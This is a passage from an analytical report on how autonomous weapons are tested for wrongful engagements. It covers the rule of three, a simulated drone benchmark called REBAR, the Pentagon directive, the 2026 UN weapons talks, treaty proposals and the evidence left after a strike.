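None of these safeguards catches every error, so an army that buys an autonomous weapon needs to know how often the weapon will attack the wrong target. Tests can measure common errors fairly cheaply, but measuring rare ones takes far more trials. The main public rules don't specify how many trials an army must run.

### Measuring the rate of wrongful engagement

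Testers can set out vehicles, dummies and buildings on a range, fly the weapon over them without its warhead, and record every object the software would have attacked. Because they know what each object is, they can count the wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on anything that isn't a valid target.

The false alarm rate depends on what the count is divided by. In the invented district with 50 targets among 10,000 objects, the detector raised 99.5 false alarms, which is 68% of its 147 alarms, 1% of the non-targets, or about 100 per search of the district. A manufacturer would rather quote the 1%. A commander deciding whether to launch needs the number per search, and the head of a school would want to know how often the weapon attacks a school when it passes over one.

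An average over all objects can't answer the last question. Suppose testers try two drones on 9,900 empty sheds and 100 schools. If the first attacks ten sheds and the second attacks ten schools, both have an accuracy of 99.9%, but the second has an error rate of 10% for schools. A more useful measure adds up the expected harm for each kind of object:

expected harm = sum of (number encountered × wrongful engagement rate × people harmed per attack)

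The first drone's clean record with schools looks reassuring, but it comes from only 100 trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has a probability p of attacking a school each time it encounters one, and the encounters are independent. The chance of no errors in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

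(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. If a weapon makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. A weapon with a higher error rate would make at least one error in more than 95% of such sets of n trials.

If the first drone makes no errors in 100 trials with schools, testers can conclude only that its error rate is below 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If the drone makes one error in those trials, the upper limit on its error rate rises to about 1 in 6,300. If engineers then retrain the software to correct the error, they have a different classifier, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero.

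Even one wrongful attack per 10,000 passes near a protected site may be too many. In a campaign with 200,000 such passes, that rate would produce about 20 wrongful attacks.

The Patriot's record in 2003 shows how easily a test can miss a deadly fault. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in about 41,000 coalition sorties. If each test flight had carried the same risk as an average sortie, 300 test flights would have had a better than 98% chance of passing without a mistake. Testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake to rule out an error rate that high.

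The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same school, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000. The same problem arises if testers fly 1,000 copies of a drone over clinics built to the same plan.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, because classifiers often do much worse after a distribution shift. Four seasons, three levels of light and ten regions make 120 combinations. If testers spread 30,000 error-free trials evenly across them, each combination gets 250, enough to support only an error rate below 1.2% for that combination. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for every combination separately would take 3.6 million error-free trials.

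Simulation can supply millions of trials, but a result without failures applies only to simulated schools. Failures in simulation are more informative than successes, because engineers can recreate a failure on a real range and see whether it happens there too. Engineers can also check some safety rules by reading the code instead of running trials. For example, if-then code that blocks every attack outside a geofence can be checked line by line, though engineers still have to test the navigation it relies on.

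Weapons that keep learning during use are the hardest to test, because their software changes after it has passed the test. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly can't go through the testing that armed forces must do before using a weapon.

### REBAR: good recognition, poor restraint

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, which tests both whether software recognises objects and what it does next. They developed it with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

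In the demonstration, a simulated four-rotor drone receives the reported approximate location of a target, such as a mobile radar. It flies there, searches in parallel strips, and marks the target when certain conditions hold, including a high enough confidence score, sightings from several angles, and the same label in consecutive frames.

The team ran 215 set-ups, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The listed values allow only 72 combinations, so either the set-ups also differed in other ways or some were near-repeats.

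REBAR breaks broad principles such as "reliable" and "governable" down into 135 checks that a computer can run on the simulation's logs. For example, the drone passes one check if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the frames that show it. Every check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The benchmark reports a score, based on the difficulty of the checks that the drone passed, and a "confidence", the share of checks that it passed.

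The score and the confidence have to be read together, because failing an easy check can raise the score. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30, with 100% confidence. In a second run, it fails the easiest check. Its confidence falls to 67%, but its score rises to 50, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the second run.

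The drone recognised civilians, enemy forces and other objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in set-ups classed as easy. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. They publish the scores only as a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

"Easy" may also be misleading. REBAR sets a run's difficulty by its easiest condition, so a run with few civilians could count as easy even if they are all very close to the target. This rule limits the credit given for a success, but weakens the claim that the drone failed at simple tasks.

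The result still matters because it separates two faults that people on the ground couldn't tell apart. The drone could recognise the bystanders, but none of the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for marking a target takes them into account. In a real attack, that omission would mainly cause collateral deaths, which a better classifier wouldn't prevent. The designers would have to add a rule for holding back around bystanders, then test whether the drone follows it.

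REBAR can't establish that a weapon is safe enough to use. Even if the drone had passed in all 215 set-ups, the rule of three would support only the claim that its error rate is below about 1.4%. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't test whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering.

### The American directive and legal review

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed public rules. The update ordered in June 2026 may have changed them, but in November Lundgren and Wood still used the January 2023 version for the American definition.

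Besides the limits on time and area described earlier, the 2023 version of the directive requires testers to check hardware and software rigorously and to try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Changes made after the main operational test require further testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or a required number of trials.

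Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Exempt systems must still be tested, but air defences much like those that shot down the two jets in 2003 can skip the senior review.

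The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. France's policy is stricter on paper. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* reports that France bans lethal autonomous weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the circumstances.

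When parties to Additional Protocol I develop or acquire a new weapon, Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A reviewer could approve a drone for the open sea and reject it for towns if testers had tried it in both. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom check what evidence the reviewers had.

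A weapons review also covers the weapon, not each attack made with it. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab apparently went where their operators sent them, and a review of the missile wouldn't have revealed the error in the target database.

Mandatory review might cover targeting software in some cases. In September, the UN expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this loose wording could extend mandatory review to sensors and analytical software that feed such a weapon. It is unclear whether governments intended that. Even this broader review would leave out software that proposes targets only for missiles with fixed coordinates.

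### The treaty text and the November conference

The expert group's September report is the text under consideration at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the group's chair, whose summary appears in an automatic United Nations transcript, the report affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons and requires control and human judgment. He said it also lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

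The report is vaguer on testing than some governments wanted. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The rule of three measures reliability, and investigators need traceability after a strike.

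Governments also disagree about what the remaining words mean. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

Early on 21 November 2026, the convention's Review Conference agreed a two-year mandate that also lets the expert group recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross committee called the agreement a missed opportunity.

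Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations at once. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties supported negotiations, and in October 163 states backed a call for them in a UN General Assembly committee. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement, as Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. Activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States for the result.

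Even a strong treaty might not cover the errors that led to the strike on Minab. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the scope of the talks is "very narrow" and leaves out much of the AI used to generate targets, Gulf News reported.

### What each proposal would prevent

The main proposals deal with different kinds of wrongful strike, and some are much easier to check than others.

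| Proposal | Wrongful strikes it could reduce | How others could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Attacks on schools, lorries and fuel tanks because of their supposed use | Examine target profiles and captured weapons |
| Limits on area and duration | Strikes in the wrong place, or after the surroundings have changed | Compare mission files and flight logs with where and when the weapon struck |
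| A ban on weapons that target people | Attacks on civilians whom software mistakes for fighters | Examine the rules that trigger an attack |
| Certification before purchase | Errors of class, and missing rules to hold back | Repeat the tests, and confirm that weapons in service run the certified software |
| Reliance on existing law | All unlawful strikes, if armies follow the law and courts enforce it | Investigate after a strike |

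The first proposal, from an August working paper by the ICRC (2026), is to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. This would rule out targeting a school that soldiers have occupied, because it is a military objective only by use. It would also have ruled out propane tanks as a target class in Zaporizhzhia. It wouldn't stop a drone from mistaking a lorry for a tank, or a civil Il-76 for a military one.

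The committee has also long supported limits on area and duration. These would reduce location errors and errors from outdated information, but they have the same weaknesses as geofences.

The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that people can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office warns that such weapons could otherwise reach armed groups and criminals. The ban on weapons that target people would protect a farmer whom a drone might mistake for a fighter, but not bus passengers if the drone mistook their bus for a troop carrier.

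To check such a ban, inspectors would need more than a list of the classes that a detector recognises, because a safe drone may also need a "person" class so that it can break off when someone walks up to its target. They would have to find out whether detecting a person starts an attack or stops one. A software update could quickly reverse that rule, so inspecting weapons in storage would provide only weak evidence of compliance.

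Under certification, a government would refuse to buy a weapon until an independent body had tested it. Test images would have to stay secret, or manufacturers could train their systems on them. The certificate should list the number of trials and the conditions tested, because a pass on summer grassland doesn't show that the weapon will work in a snowy town. Certification would do little about errors in target databases unless it also covered the software and procedures staff use to check those databases.

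Russia is the clearest supporter of relying on existing law. It told the September meeting that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, that each state should choose its own forms of control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Existing law has the widest reach, since it applies to software, old databases and deliberate attacks. But it sets no error rate or testing standard for commanders, and Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches".

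These proposals are mostly compatible. Limits on targets and area would reduce the testing needed for certification, because testers would have fewer kinds of objects and surroundings to cover. For weapons that search for their own targets, combining the proposals seems more useful than a general demand for human control, because inspectors would have specific limits to check.

### Records after a strike

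For a planned strike on a building, the attacker normally has the database entry, the intelligence behind it, the collateral damage estimate, legal advice, approvals and the coordinates loaded into the weapon. Aircraft may also record video, and satellites can photograph the damage. For an autonomous weapon, investigators also need the target profile, the software version, the permitted area and a log of what the weapon detected.

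Different records reveal different errors. The detection log can show that a drone labelled a lorry as a launcher. The dates in a target file can show that a clinic had replaced the barracks, and the navigation log can show that the weapon was over the wrong village. Evidence that a commander deliberately chose a civilian object is more likely to be in the orders or the target profile.

Diller and colleagues' simulated drone keeps a log of its movements, the objects it recognises and its decisions, so that engineers can tell failures of recognition from failures of reasoning. On a real munition, the explosion would probably destroy the log. Before impact, the weapon could transmit its position, the target's label and the confidence score in a message of about 100 bytes. Jamming might block the message, and a drone without an antenna couldn't send it.

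An army can preserve evidence even if the weapon is destroyed by keeping an exact copy of its software and mission file at the launch site. Investigators can later run the software on pictures of the object the weapon hit. If it repeatedly labels a school as a barracks, for example, they have probably found the cause of the misidentification. If it doesn't, the cause may still have been an angle or shadow that the pictures don't reproduce.

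A state that keeps such records can usually establish whether its own forces used AI, but that question is too broad to be very useful. American planners used Maven at many stages of the campaign against Iran, so the answer for most planned strikes there may be yes. Investigators need to know whether software proposed the target, what it displayed about the age of the intelligence, and whether anyone overrode a warning. Even with complete logs, they can't fully determine how much a recommendation influenced the officer who read it.

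The state that was attacked has much less evidence. Fragments can identify a Tomahawk, but they don't show whether a person or a program put the building on the target list. A drone that comes down intact can reveal more, as the unencrypted computers in Ukraine did.

States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but they have no general duty to publish software logs. The Pentagon, for example, has not released its records of the Minab strike, which could show whether software ranked the school as a target.
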